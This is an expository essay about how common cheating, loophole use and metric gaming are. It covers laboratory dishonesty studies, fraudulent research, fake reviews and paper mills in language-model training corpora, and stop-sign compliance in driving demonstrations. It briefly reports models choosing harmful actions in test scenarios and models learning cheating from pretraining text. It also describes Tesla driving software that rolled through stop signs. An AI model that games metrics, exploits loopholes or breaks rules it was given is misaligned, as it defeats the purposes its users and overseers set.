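The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their blog Data Colada. They argue that such an average depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. One project offered people a chocolate if a coin landed on the right side, and the synthesis counted it 48 times because the project had three versions in each of 16 countries. Only 18% of people lied, perhaps because many did not want the chocolate. Counting the project once would raise the coin-flip figure from 30% to 35%. The synthesis also included an experiment in which "100%"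 of people lied, but that figure covered only those who had turned down a better-paid game to play one where they could cheat.

Gerlach and colleagues admitted and corrected the errors, which lowered the die-roll figure to 50% and left the coin-flip figure at 30%. The two tasks still differ, but the objection to the averages also still holds. In single experiments, the estimated share of liars ranged from 0% to 100%. It is reasonable to conclude that a large minority, and often about half, of the people in such experiments will lie for small sums when nobody can catch them. A more exact figure would depend mostly on which experiments were included.

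### One word short of a goal

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested the effect of giving people a target, which dice experiments don't do. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. They told the first group only to do their best. They gave the second group a goal of nine words per round, which only the top tenth of students had reached in a trial run. The third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

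Afterwards the students checked their own words against a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine or more. Those with a cash reward paid themselves from an envelope. Everyone put the word lists and the answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so it seemed impossible to compare them. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match the two sheets without learning anyone's name.

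| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Claimed nine words falsely at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Claimed nine words falsely when they had made eight | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Some of these claims were honest mistakes, such as accepting a word that was not in the dictionary. In the group without a goal, students understated their results about as often as they overstated them, as you would expect if they were careless. In the two groups with goals, overstatement was clearly more common.

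Students rarely made up a success entirely. Those with goals who made both true and false reports had found an average of 7.5 words in the rounds they overstated and 5 in the rounds where they admitted missing the goal. Only one student in the cash group took money without first claiming to have earned it, and that student took one extra dollar.

In the cash group, 30% of students made a false claim, but only about 10% of the group's reports were false, because most offenders did so once or twice in seven rounds. When students were one word short, 48% of reports were false. New York teachers raised a similar share of near misses to a pass (44%), although they were mostly helping someone else and the similarity may be chance.

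The experiment is stronger evidence that targets cause false reporting than anything from the Atlanta or Wells Fargo cases, because the groups differed only by chance and in their instructions. But it was small. Ten people reported falsely in the group that had a goal but no cash reward, compared with six in the group that had no goal. That difference is barely statistically significant, and only because Schweitzer and colleagues assumed its direction in advance. The result for the cash group is firmer, but they could not show that cash added to the effect of the goal itself.

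The students with goals also made slightly more words, 5.8 and 6.2 a round against 5.5 for those without, but the differences could be due to chance. Schweitzer and colleagues think the differences were small because the one-minute limit left little room for extra effort. Employees who can meet a hard target by working longer might do that instead of lying, so targets probably lead to false reports less often in such jobs than in the experiment.

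### Loopholes as an alternative to refusal

Nearly all these experiments measure false statements, but a person can use a loophole without making one. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) studied how children use loopholes. A mother tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The girl wants to keep playing, so she piles all her toys on the bed. In another family, a parent said "You need to do some reading", and the child read one sentence.

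The researchers surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. They explained what a loophole was, gave examples, and checked that the parents could tell one from plain disobedience. According to the parents, 45% of the children were using loopholes at the time and another 15% had done so in the past. Children typically started at five or six, peaked at seven or eight, and tapered off at nine or ten. During those years, they found a loophole every few days to every few weeks.

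The 60% is the share of children who had ever used a loophole, and the sample includes three- and four-year-olds who may not have started yet. The share of instructions that children evade must be far smaller. If a child hears 20 instructions a day and uses one loophole a week, the rate is 1 in 140. Parents could also report only the cases they noticed and remembered, and they are more likely to remember the funny ones.

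Bridgers and colleagues think people use loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but refusing openly would hurt them too much. Most requests are ambiguous if one ignores what the speaker obviously wants, so a listener can act on another meaning that the words allow and later claim to have misunderstood. In Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'*, Bridgers said that outright refusal can feel risky even when a person does not want to cooperate. Workers and soldiers who could not stand their orders but were afraid to disobey have long misunderstood them on purpose.

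To test whether children get in less trouble for using a loophole than for disobeying, Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to read short stories in which a child obeyed a parent, disobeyed, or found a loophole. The adults rated how much trouble the child would be in on a scale from 0 to 3. They rated loopholes about 0.65 points lower than disobedience, and expected the parent to be less upset and more amused. In a pilot with 20 children aged four to ten, the difference was 0.6 points among the younger half and almost 1.2 among the older. Some of the older children could explain how the loophole worked. One said that the girl was doing what her mother said "but not exactly what her mom meant".

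*Learning Loopholes*, a later paper from the same group, reports four studies with 733 participants. Children again expected loopholes to lead to less trouble than disobedience, and they predicted that other children would use loopholes more when parent and child wanted different things. These beliefs about characters in stories support the explanation, but the researchers did not measure how often people choose a loophole over a refusal when they face a real choice.

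Nobody has measured in a comparable way how often adults use loopholes at work. To count cases like the surgical department that restarts a patient's clock, a researcher would have to decide what each instruction was meant to achieve.

### From the laboratory to real conduct

Abeler and colleagues list six studies that link cheating in tasks like the die roll to behavior outside the task. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang gave a dice task to government nurses in India and found that those who reported suspiciously high rolls were also more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Zhixin Dai and colleagues found that public transport passengers in Lyon who dodged fares cheated more. Jan Potters and Jan Stoop deliberately overpaid some Dutch participants, and those who had probably cheated in the laboratory were less likely to mention the overpayment when asked. Alain Cohn and Michel Maréchal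 linked cheating on coin flips to misconduct among Swiss school pupils and, in a study with another colleague, to rule-breaking among prisoners. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz compared 23 countries and found more dishonest dice reports where corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud were more common.

These studies are evidence that laboratory cheating is more than just a game. But several of the samples are small (Potters and Stoop had 102 participants), and a correlation only shows that people who cheat more in one place tend to cheat more in the other. It doesn't show that they cheat equally often in both, so a nurse who exaggerates half her dice rolls is not necessarily absent half the time.

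Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a synthesis of experiments in which 10,923 people could lie together, found the same. In one German study by Johannes Abeler and two colleagues, interviewers phoned people at home and asked them to toss a coin and report the result for money. The reports were close to what honest people would have given. Perhaps people feel less bound by ordinary rules in a laboratory, where the money comes from a research budget and the task has no other purpose.

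Field rates can also be higher than laboratory rates. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite a study of newspapers sold from unattended boxes, where customers paid on average a third of the price. So scaling down a laboratory rate by a fixed amount does not give a workplace rate. Laboratory experiments most resemble reports that nobody can check, such as cash income on a tax return, and are a poor guide to records that somebody else also reports.

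### The retracted paper on signatures

One famous field experiment on false reporting was based on fabricated data. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published a paper claiming that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, before they start, rather than at the bottom. They reported two laboratory experiments and one with a car insurer's customers, who had to state their mileage and could expect to pay less if they reported lower mileage. Customers who signed at the top appeared to report about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

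In 2020 the five authors and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect, and they posted the original insurance data. Anonymous researchers examined the file and worked with the Data Colada bloggers, who published the results in August 2021. Most drivers cover a moderate distance and a few cover a very long one, but in this file a customer was as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. People also tend to round their mileage, but only the first set of readings showed this. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them.

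In 2023 the bloggers also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies committing misconduct.

The retraction removes the best-known evidence that moving a signature makes people more honest, and the failed replications are a separate reason to doubt the idea. It also removes what looked like a rare field measurement of how much ordinary customers understate a figure when a higher one would cost them money. If the data had been real, drivers who signed at the bottom would have understated their mileage by at least 9% on average compared with those who signed at the top.

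The die-roll estimates don't depend on this paper, because dozens of other research groups have run the task. Abeler and colleagues obtained the raw data for 54 of their 90 studies, which allows checks like the one on the insurance file.

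## How much gaming the text used to train language models contains

Most gaming never becomes public text. A falsely reported die roll stays in a laboratory's data file, and an altered answer sheet goes into a school district's storeroom. Language models learn mainly from web pages, which contain gaming in other forms. Some are news reports, court records, confessions or advice about gaming. Some exist only because of gaming, such as search spam, fake reviews and scientific articles that companies fabricate and sell. Others contain false statements that nobody has detected, so they read like honest pages.

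Learning to predict the next word of a fake review teaches a model to write fake reviews, whereas a news report about them teaches it how reporters write. A single total for all text connected with gaming would therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do.

### Why mentions do not track frequency

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch reporting bias. They used Google's phrase counts from roughly a trillion words of web text from about 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, compared with 725,000 for "breathed" and 610,000 for "hugged". "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. Taken at face value, these counts would mean people are late 94% of the time.

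They also set mentions of crashes beside American accident records for 2006. The last column here divides one by the other.

| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The text also covers other years and countries, so the figures per crash mean little on their own, but the contrast between them is very large. Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that writers leave out what readers would assume and dwell on what they themselves find important or interesting. They also leave out unusual things that are trivial, like a scratch on somebody's arm.

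These habits can make gaming look either more or less common than it is. Tampering with answer sheets looks more common because hardly anyone writes about the teachers who leave them alone. But people also rarely write about minor gaming, such as a colleague closing a support ticket too early on a Friday, so it looks less common. The Atlanta scandal, with its trial and appeals, probably got far more coverage than the New York teachers who raised tens of thousands of exam scores over a pass mark, so the number of articles about each would be a poor guide to their relative size.

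A model's answers don't have to match how often things are mentioned in its training text, though. Researchers have tested this with colours, because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) confirmed that large text collections mention colour less often for objects that have one typical colour. Smaller language models made this reporting bias worse. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM, two of the largest models of the time, on the typical colours of objects. The results suggested that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that models overcome the bias to some extent but still tend to reflect their training text.

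Today's models are far more capable than those, so the finding that size helps is probably the more relevant one. But colour is an easy case, because a model can infer what a banana looks like from recipes, paint names and children's books. Hospital clerks who falsify dates are careful not to put it in writing, so a model has much less evidence to learn from. Even a model that could somehow estimate the true rate would still learn, in pretraining, to continue each page the way such pages usually continue.

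### What condemnation may teach a model

Much of the text that describes gaming also condemns it. This may matter because a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. An account of a principal who changed pupils' answers usually goes on to describe a dismissal, an indictment or an angry parent. A model trained on many such accounts learns that people disapprove of cheating, and that careful, informative writers tend to disapprove of it too. If developers later train the model to act as an honest assistant, it has already learned in detail what an honest person would refuse to do.

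The same pages also describe how to cheat. The Atlanta investigators explained how a teacher got into sealed test booklets, and a reader could use that explanation even though the investigators disapproved. The pages are also mostly about people who got caught. In surveys, far more scientists admit to fabricating or altering data than the authorities catch, but a model trained only on the confirmed cases would predict that fraud nearly always ends in disgrace.

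Some people who write about gaming approve of it. Students swap tips on getting AI-written essays past a detector, and marketers advise each other on climbing the search rankings. A hundred pages like these could well affect a model differently from a hundred court judgments, so anyone who counts text about gaming should also record what the writer thinks of it.

The best evidence that such framing matters comes from text about AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that models chose harmful actions less often in test scenarios if their pretraining text included extra documents in which AI systems behave well. They did not test stories about human cheats, and a model trained to act as an AI assistant may take less of its behaviour from stories about schoolteachers than from stories about AI assistants. The researchers also flagged 9.3% of the pretraining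 data in this experiment as related to AI, but that figure does not measure how much of the data describes cheating.

### Search spam and fake reviews

Filling a web page with popular search terms to attract visitors is a clear case of metric gaming, because search engines rank pages by signs of relevance and the spammer fakes those signs. In 2006 Alexandros Ntoulas and three colleagues at Microsoft reported that they had manually inspected 17,168 randomly chosen English pages from a large web crawl and classed 13.8% as spam.

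Developers clean such a crawl before training a model on it, and the share in the cleaned text is much lower. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned English web text into 24 formats, such as news article, personal blog and user review. They had a large language model label 100,000 pages, trained a much smaller model to imitate its labels, and ran the smaller model on all the text. "Spam / Ads" made up 2.2% of the tokens.

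That 2.2% could be too high as a rate of gaming, because the label also covers short advertisements, which can be honest, and pages with no apparent purpose. It could be too low because each page gets only one format, so a list of the ten best vacuum cleaners written purely to rank well in searches may be labeled a list instead of spam. The small model also makes mistakes. Its label matched the large model's on 91.8% of the pages where the large model was confident, but on only 80.5% for the worst of the 24 formats. If it wrongly labeled one in a hundred of the pages that weren't spam as spam, those pages would make up nearly half of the 2.2%.

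Spam is more common among the pages that people find through search engines. In a 2024 study, Janek Bevendorff and colleagues followed the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which earn the writer a commission on sales, but most of the search results did. On average, higher-ranked pages were also more heavily optimised for search engines and showed signs of poorer writing. Affiliate links are lawful and many of the reviews are presumably sincere, so the share of pages with these links is not a rate of gaming either. But the findings suggest that a developer who collected training text through a search engine would pick up more of this material than one who sampled the web at random.

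Fake reviews are harder to count because a convincing one looks real. In a 2016 study of Boston restaurants, Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas found that software at the review site Yelp had hidden about 16% of reviews as suspicious. The true share of fakes could be higher or lower, because the software almost certainly hides some honest reviews and misses some fake ones. A 2023 study for the British government estimated that 11–15% of reviews in three common categories of online shopping were fake.

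User reviews made up 1.9% of the text that Wettig and colleagues labelled. If 16% of that were fake, fake reviews would make up about 0.3% of the corpus. This rough estimate could be too high, because the reviews Yelp hides don't appear on a restaurant's main page, so a crawler may miss the worst of them. It could also be too low, because many reviews are on shop pages that count as "product page" instead. The share is probably still well below 1%, because reviews are a small part of the web.

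### Paper mills

A paper mill is a business that sells low-quality or invented scientific articles to researchers who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) combines several experts' lists of suspected paper-mill articles into one list of 32,786. The experts usually find these articles by looking for passages, images or other features that articles by supposedly unrelated authors should not share.

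Paper mills produce articles in bulk. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 articles that each shared images with at least one other. Linked articles tended to come from the same publishers at about the same time, as one would expect if a mill keeps a stock of pictures and places articles in batches. One organisation advertised guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals, which has included 188 journals since 2018. A journal about HIV care had published an article on roasting hazelnuts, and in five journals on the organisation's list, between 34% and 98.7% of articles had nothing to do with the journal's subject.

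A few people can let a lot of gaming through. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, the researchers flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, mostly because an unusually large share of the articles they accepted were later retracted or publicly criticized. Those editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. As with Volkswagen's software, using the share of people involved to estimate the share of text affected would give a figure that is far too low.

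Estimating paper mills' share of the scientific literature from the 32,786 suspected articles requires knowing how many the experts missed. Richardson and colleagues cite a consensus that the vast majority of paper-mill products remain undetected, and The New York Times (2025) reported an estimate that the true number may be 100 times as high. Scientists published about 5.6 million journal and conference articles in 2020. Over ten years at that pace, the known suspects would make up 0.06% of the total, and 100 times as many would make up 6%. The true share could fall between these figures or outside them. Some publishers report that up to one in seven of the manuscripts they receive probably comes from a paper mill, but many of those never get published.

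The number of suspected paper-mill articles has doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all publications doubles every 15 years. If both trends held for three years, the share of suspect articles would rise about three and a half times. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the growth may come from people searching harder, and that fraud on this scale could have long gone unnoticed.

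The share also depends heavily on the subject. Journals have retracted about 0.1% of articles on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, but in peak years about 4% of articles on microRNAs and cancer, a field that experts suspect paper mills favour. Language models learn about microRNAs and cancer from articles much like these, so an average for all of science would understate how much fabricated research on that topic they have learned from.

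### The Enron emails

Training corpora seldom include the internal records of an organisation that committed fraud. One well-documented exception is the Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020 for training language models. It contains emails from the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. American regulators investigating manipulation of electricity markets later published about half a million emails from some 150 Enron employees. EleutherAI's researchers included them because they wanted examples of email, which rarely appears on public web pages.

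The emails take up 0.88 of the Pile's 825 gibibytes, or about 0.1%. The recommended training mix repeats some parts of the corpus more than others and includes the emails twice, which raises their share to 0.14%. Most are ordinary office email, such as meeting times, gas contracts, lunch plans and forwarded jokes. If one in a hundred concerned manipulating markets or accounts (a figure chosen only for illustration), those messages would make up 14 of every million words the model trains on.

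That is very little, but unlike a newspaper's account of the scandal, the emails show how people inside such a company write to each other while it is going on. Such material would be hard to label, because a trader's message asking a colleague to move some power from one place to another may read the same whether he is doing his job or rigging a market.

### What quality filters remove

Most open corpora come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) started with 248 billion documents from 101 Common Crawl snapshots and kept 23.6 billion, discarding 90.5%. They first removed duplicates, which made up 71.6% of the original documents. They then dropped documents not in English, about half of what remained. Finally, they applied quality rules, which removed 32% of the rest. The rules reject pages with fewer than 50 words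 or with heavily repeated phrases, and most pages with more than ten words from a list of obscenities.

None of these rules checks whether a page is true, so they remove crude spam, which repeats itself, but keep fluent fake reviews. Removing duplicates also changes how much text describes gaming. If 300 websites carry the same agency report on a cheating scandal, removing exact copies leaves one, which corrects some of the reporting bias, but 300 separately written reports would all remain.

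Many developers also rank pages with a trained model and keep only the highest-ranked ones. Wettig and colleagues compared two such filters on their 200 billion tokens, keeping about 30 billion each time. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages by how educational they seem. The DCLM filter gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with the language model GPT-4.

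| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter kept only about 3% of the spam but more than half of the academic writing. It therefore removes search spam well, but it probably works badly on paper-mill articles, which imitate the style it scores highly. If 6% of academic writing came from paper mills and the filter kept it at the same rate as the rest, filtering would raise the paper mills' share of the corpus from 0.16% to about 0.6%, more than spam and advertisements combined. Paper-mill articles may be clumsier than real ones and score lower, which would make the rise smaller.

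The two filters also differ in which descriptions of gaming they keep. Both reduce the share of news, which tends to condemn cheats, but DCLM's filter raises the share of forums and comment sections, where people are more likely to boast about cheating or give advice on it. These figures don't show how many of the forum pages concern gaming, so the effect could be tiny.

### Gaming that reads like honest text

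Paper-mill articles and fake reviews can be detected, at least in principle. Much other gaming leaves text that nobody could pick out by reading it, because the evidence is outside the text. If someone falsely records a waiting time of 13 days, for example, a reader would need to know the actual wait to notice.

Even articles that experts have publicly challenged can still look like honest work. Richardson and colleagues note that image duplication of this kind means the studies did not happen as described, but journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 articles with shared images. The rest remain in the literature as ordinary findings. A corpus may contain even the retracted articles without their retraction notices, which are often on a different page.

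The only way to estimate how much honest-looking gaming a corpus contains is to take rates from audits and other outside checks and apply them to the matching part of the text. For example, American listed companies must publish annual reports, which anyone can download. If about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year, as the study of Arthur Andersen's former clients estimated, about one in ten of their annual reports comes from a company that was deceiving its investors. But a report can run to hundreds of pages, and nearly all the sentences in it may be true, so the rate per sentence might be a hundredth of the rate per report, or less.

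Elisabeth Bik and her colleagues found image duplication that looked deliberate in about 2% of the biology papers they checked. If the rate were the same across all academic writing, which it may not be, articles with such images would make up about 0.05% of the cleaned web text. Most of the words in those articles would still accurately describe real methods and earlier work.

A model can learn the pattern that many false figures make together, even though it cannot learn from a single false figure that it is false. Some English ambulance services' records showed a spike in response times at eight minutes, and a model trained on those records would learn to reproduce the spike even without any text that mentions gaming. Searching the corpus for words such as "falsified" would therefore not find the cause.

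### How to count gaming in a corpus, and why it is hard

*Organize the Web* and *Essential-Web v1.0* label text by subject, format and quality, but neither has a label for cheating or gaming, so neither provides a direct count. The closest topic in *Organize the Web* is "Crime & Law", with 3.1% of the text, but it includes everything about courts and police and leaves out financial crime, which goes under "Finance & Business".

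Either could be extended to estimate how much of the text involves gaming. Hojel and colleagues had a language model with 32 billion parameters label a sample of pages in 12 categories, then trained a model about one-sixtieth the size to do the same. The small model labelled all 23.6 billion documents in about a week on 512 graphics processors. A researcher could add labels for whether a page describes gaming, whether the writer approves of it, and whether the page itself looks like a product of gaming. A random sample of the documents would be enough to estimate a share. The researcher would need to label all of them only to remove the flagged pages or to train a second model without them.

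The trouble is that relevant pages are probably rare, and a classifier's mistakes on the other pages can swamp them. Suppose that 0.5% of documents are relevant. (For comparison, mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl.) Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which could include pages about cheat codes for video games, cheat sheets for programmers and unfaithful husbands. In a million documents, it would produce these results:

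| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 49,750 | 54,250 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 945,250 | 945,750 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 5.4% of all documents, but only about 8% of those are relevant. Using 5.4% as the share of documents that contain gaming would overstate that share by a factor of 11.

If the researcher knows both error rates, a simple correction recovers the right answer:

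true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.05425 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.005

But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply that 1.1% of documents are relevant, more than twice the estimate at 5%. At 5.4%, it would imply only 0.03%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check the classifier's output on about 180,000 irrelevant documents.

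A better method is to use the classifier only to sort documents into flagged and unflagged piles, then have people read a sample from each. Reading 4,000 random documents would turn up about 20 relevant ones and give an estimate of 0.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Reading 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged documents instead would cut the margin to about 0.1 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the unflagged pile, where readers would expect to find one relevant document in 2,000 but might easily find none or three.

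The readers would also have to agree on what counts as gaming. Teaching to the test, an undisclosed affiliate link and an optimistic company forecast are all borderline, and pages like these may be much more common than pages about outright falsification. A strict definition and a loose one could easily give shares that differ by a factor of ten, as they do in surveys of scientists. Because the readers would see only the page, a fake review good enough to fool a site's customers would probably fool the readers too. Their count would therefore cover descriptions of gaming and obvious spam fairly well, but miss nearly all successful deception.

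## Rule-breaking in recorded human actions used as demonstrations

If a person breaks a rule in a recorded demonstration of their work, nothing in the recording marks it as a breach, whereas a writer who describes cheating usually lets the reader know what to think of it.

Recordings also avoid much of the reporting bias that distorts text. Hardly anyone writes about rolling past a stop sign on the way to work, but a camera in the car records it every time. The rate of rule-breaking in recordings can therefore be close to the true rate for the people recorded. It may still differ from the rate among people in general, because those who agree to be recorded may be more careful than others, and people who know about the camera may behave better.

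Driving is the best-documented case, and its violations are unusually easy to detect because the data contain both the rule and the breach. The front camera shows the stop sign and the car logs its own speed, so a program could label every failure to stop. A recording of a support worker closing unsolved tickets contains nothing a program could check in the same way.

What a system learns from such recordings depends on the training method. Suppose 15 of 100 drivers stop fully at an empty junction and the other 85 roll through at 6 mph. A system that learns these probabilities and samples its actions from them will stop 15% of the time. A system that always takes the most common action will never stop. A system trained to minimise the squared difference between its speed and the drivers' speeds will also never stop, because it will learn to drive at their average speed of 5.1 mph, which none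 of them chose.

### How many drivers stop at a stop sign

In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest reports watching drivers from a parked car at three stop signs in Berkeley, California, in February and March 1967. He took his definitions from a police training brochure. A full stop meant that the car stopped moving forward, even for a moment. A rolling stop meant passing the sign at 2 to 10 mph, and a half stop meant passing at 10 to 20 mph. He excluded drivers who had waited for crossing cars, since he could not tell whether the sign or the traffic had stopped them. Of the remaining 391 drivers, 14% made a full stop, 62% made a rolling stop, 21% made a half stop, and 4% did not slow down.

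In Feest's sample, 78% of the 72 drivers who met cross-traffic stopped fully, compared with 15% of the 169 who had a clear road. In 1934 the psychologist Floyd Allport had reported a similar rate, 75.5%, among 2,114 drivers, all of whom had met cross-traffic. A sociology textbook later used his figures as evidence that most people conform to rules.

Putting the two groups together gives 34%, a figure that depends on how busy the road was:

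share stopping fully = 0.30 × 78% + 0.70 × 15% = 34%

At a busier junction, where 70% of drivers met cross-traffic, the same people would have a compliance rate of 59% without being any more obedient. In Quebec between 1979 and 1985, the psychologist Stuart McKelvie similarly found that 59–78% of drivers stopped fully when there was cross-traffic and 12–33% when there was none.

Drivers in Qatar seem to have reacted to traffic differently. *Investigating Driver Behavior at Minor-Street Stop-Controlled Intersections in Qatar* (Shaaban, Wood and Gayah, 2017) found that drivers were more likely to ignore the sign when they noticed a vehicle or pedestrian approaching, apparently because they wanted to get through first. About 25% of the drivers came to a complete stop. That count included occasions both with and without cross-traffic, so the comparable Berkeley figure is 34%, not 14%, and the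 comparison doesn't suggest that drivers in Qatar are more law-abiding.

The most recent count found more drivers stopping than the mixed-traffic figures from Berkeley and Qatar, although its sponsors presented it as alarming. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* (2026), a press release from a cycling organisation and the camera company Obvio, reports that 44.5% of vehicles did not properly stop at stop signs, so 55.5% did. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* was based on 30 minutes of camera observation at each of 37 stop signs, along with many traffic lights and yield signs, in places where the community had raised safety concerns. Neither document gives the speed below which a car counted as stopped, but Obvio sells cameras for traffic enforcement, which the study recommends, so it had no reason to choose a lenient definition. The documents also don't separate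 drivers who had to wait for traffic, so the 55.5% probably includes many people who stopped because another car was coming.

| Study | Signs and sample | What counted as a stop | Drivers who met cross-traffic | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feest | 3 in Berkeley, 391 drivers | Forward motion ceases | Left out | 14% |
| Shaaban and colleagues | Minor streets in Qatar | Complete stop | Included | About 25% |
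| Bicycle Colorado | 37 in Colorado, half an hour each | "Proper" stop, no speed given | Not separated | 55.5% |

Measured compliance with stop signs depends as much on how a stop is defined as on the traffic. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a round-up on an Arizona cycling-law website, cites a traffic-engineering worksheet with a separate category, "practically stopped", for cars moving at up to 3 mph. An observer at the kerb can easily mistake such a car for a stationary one, but a speed sensor will detect the movement. McKelvie counted a stop only if the car stood still for two seconds, which is stricter than the law.

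The same round-up lists rates of voluntary full stops as low as 4.6% and 1%. The 1% comes from John Trinkaus, who saw full stops fall from about 37% over 17 years at four residential junctions. The signs there seem to have been put up to slow cars and discourage through traffic, and drivers may have thought them pointless. Feest suspected something similar in Berkeley, where drivers often had to move past the line to see into the cross street. Full stops there ranged from 11% at the sign with the worst view to 20% at the one with the best. But a later study of 66 intersections found more violations where the view was clear, so Feest's three signs are weak evidence that full stops are rarer where the view is poor.

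In Berkeley, 21% of drivers with a passenger made a full stop, against 10% of drivers on their own. Woldeamanuel, in *Stopping Behavior of Drivers at Stop-Controlled Intersections*, also found that passengers, and police within a block, were related to whether drivers stopped completely. Recordings from a front camera would usually miss both, so the system's data would show different actions on streets that look identical, and the system would have to treat the difference as chance.

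Police records would have been useless for estimating any of these rates. Berkeley's police issued 617 citations for stop-sign violations in all of 1966, while Feest alone saw more than 330 violations at three signs on a few days.

An American research programme fitted instruments to the cars of about 3,100 volunteers in six states between 2011 and 2014 and recorded some 5 million trips. InTrans' *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022) summarises an analysis of these recordings, in which drivers at all-way stops were 7.6 times as likely to make a full or rolling stop if another driver was on one of the other approaches. The researchers grouped full and rolling stops together, which is sensible for studying crashes, but the result therefore cannot show how many drivers obeyed the law.

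How often drivers break the rules varies widely, even among intersections. In the Colorado study, 44.5% of vehicles failed to stop properly at stop signs, but the rate of red-light violations was 1.7%. A system that copied these drivers exactly would break the rules far more often at stop signs than at red lights.

### Whether a rolling stop is metric gaming

Most rolling stops break a rule without gaming a metric, because the driver is saving a few seconds and isn't being scored. If an insurer scored drivers on how rarely they braked hard, a driver who ran late amber lights to protect their score would be gaming a metric.

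A driver who makes a rolling stop, slowing to walking pace and looking both ways, breaks the words of the rule but may well serve its purpose, which is to avoid collisions. This is close to the reverse of loophole use, as when a child told to do some reading reads one sentence and so follows the words of the instruction while defeating its purpose. Feest noted that one could argue the "living law", the rule as people apply it, permits rolling stops. On that reading, 76% of his drivers complied to some extent, and only the 4% who never slowed were truly reckless.

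Bicycle Colorado argues that cyclists and pedestrians rely on drivers to stop fully and look, and that rolling stops put them at immediate risk. A driver who hasn't noticed a cyclist will feel as sure that the road is clear as one who has checked properly. How much harm rolling stops do is disputable, but they plainly violate the law as written.

The stop-sign rates are therefore not direct evidence of how often people falsify records or exploit targets. They do show how much ordinary rule-breaking a set of demonstrations can contain when most people regard the rule as a formality and seldom get caught. Recordings of office work could also contain many violations, such as skipped checklists and shared passwords, but nobody has counted those nearly as well.

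### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner supervises. In October 2020 Tesla released a version that could roll through stop signs. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. It did so only if the owner had switched the feature on, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, the view was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise it came to a complete stop.

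Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then agreed to recall 53,822 cars by sending them a software update that disabled the feature. The company said it knew of no related crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. But NHTSA (2022) cited the crash risk from failing to stop at a stop sign as the reason for concern.

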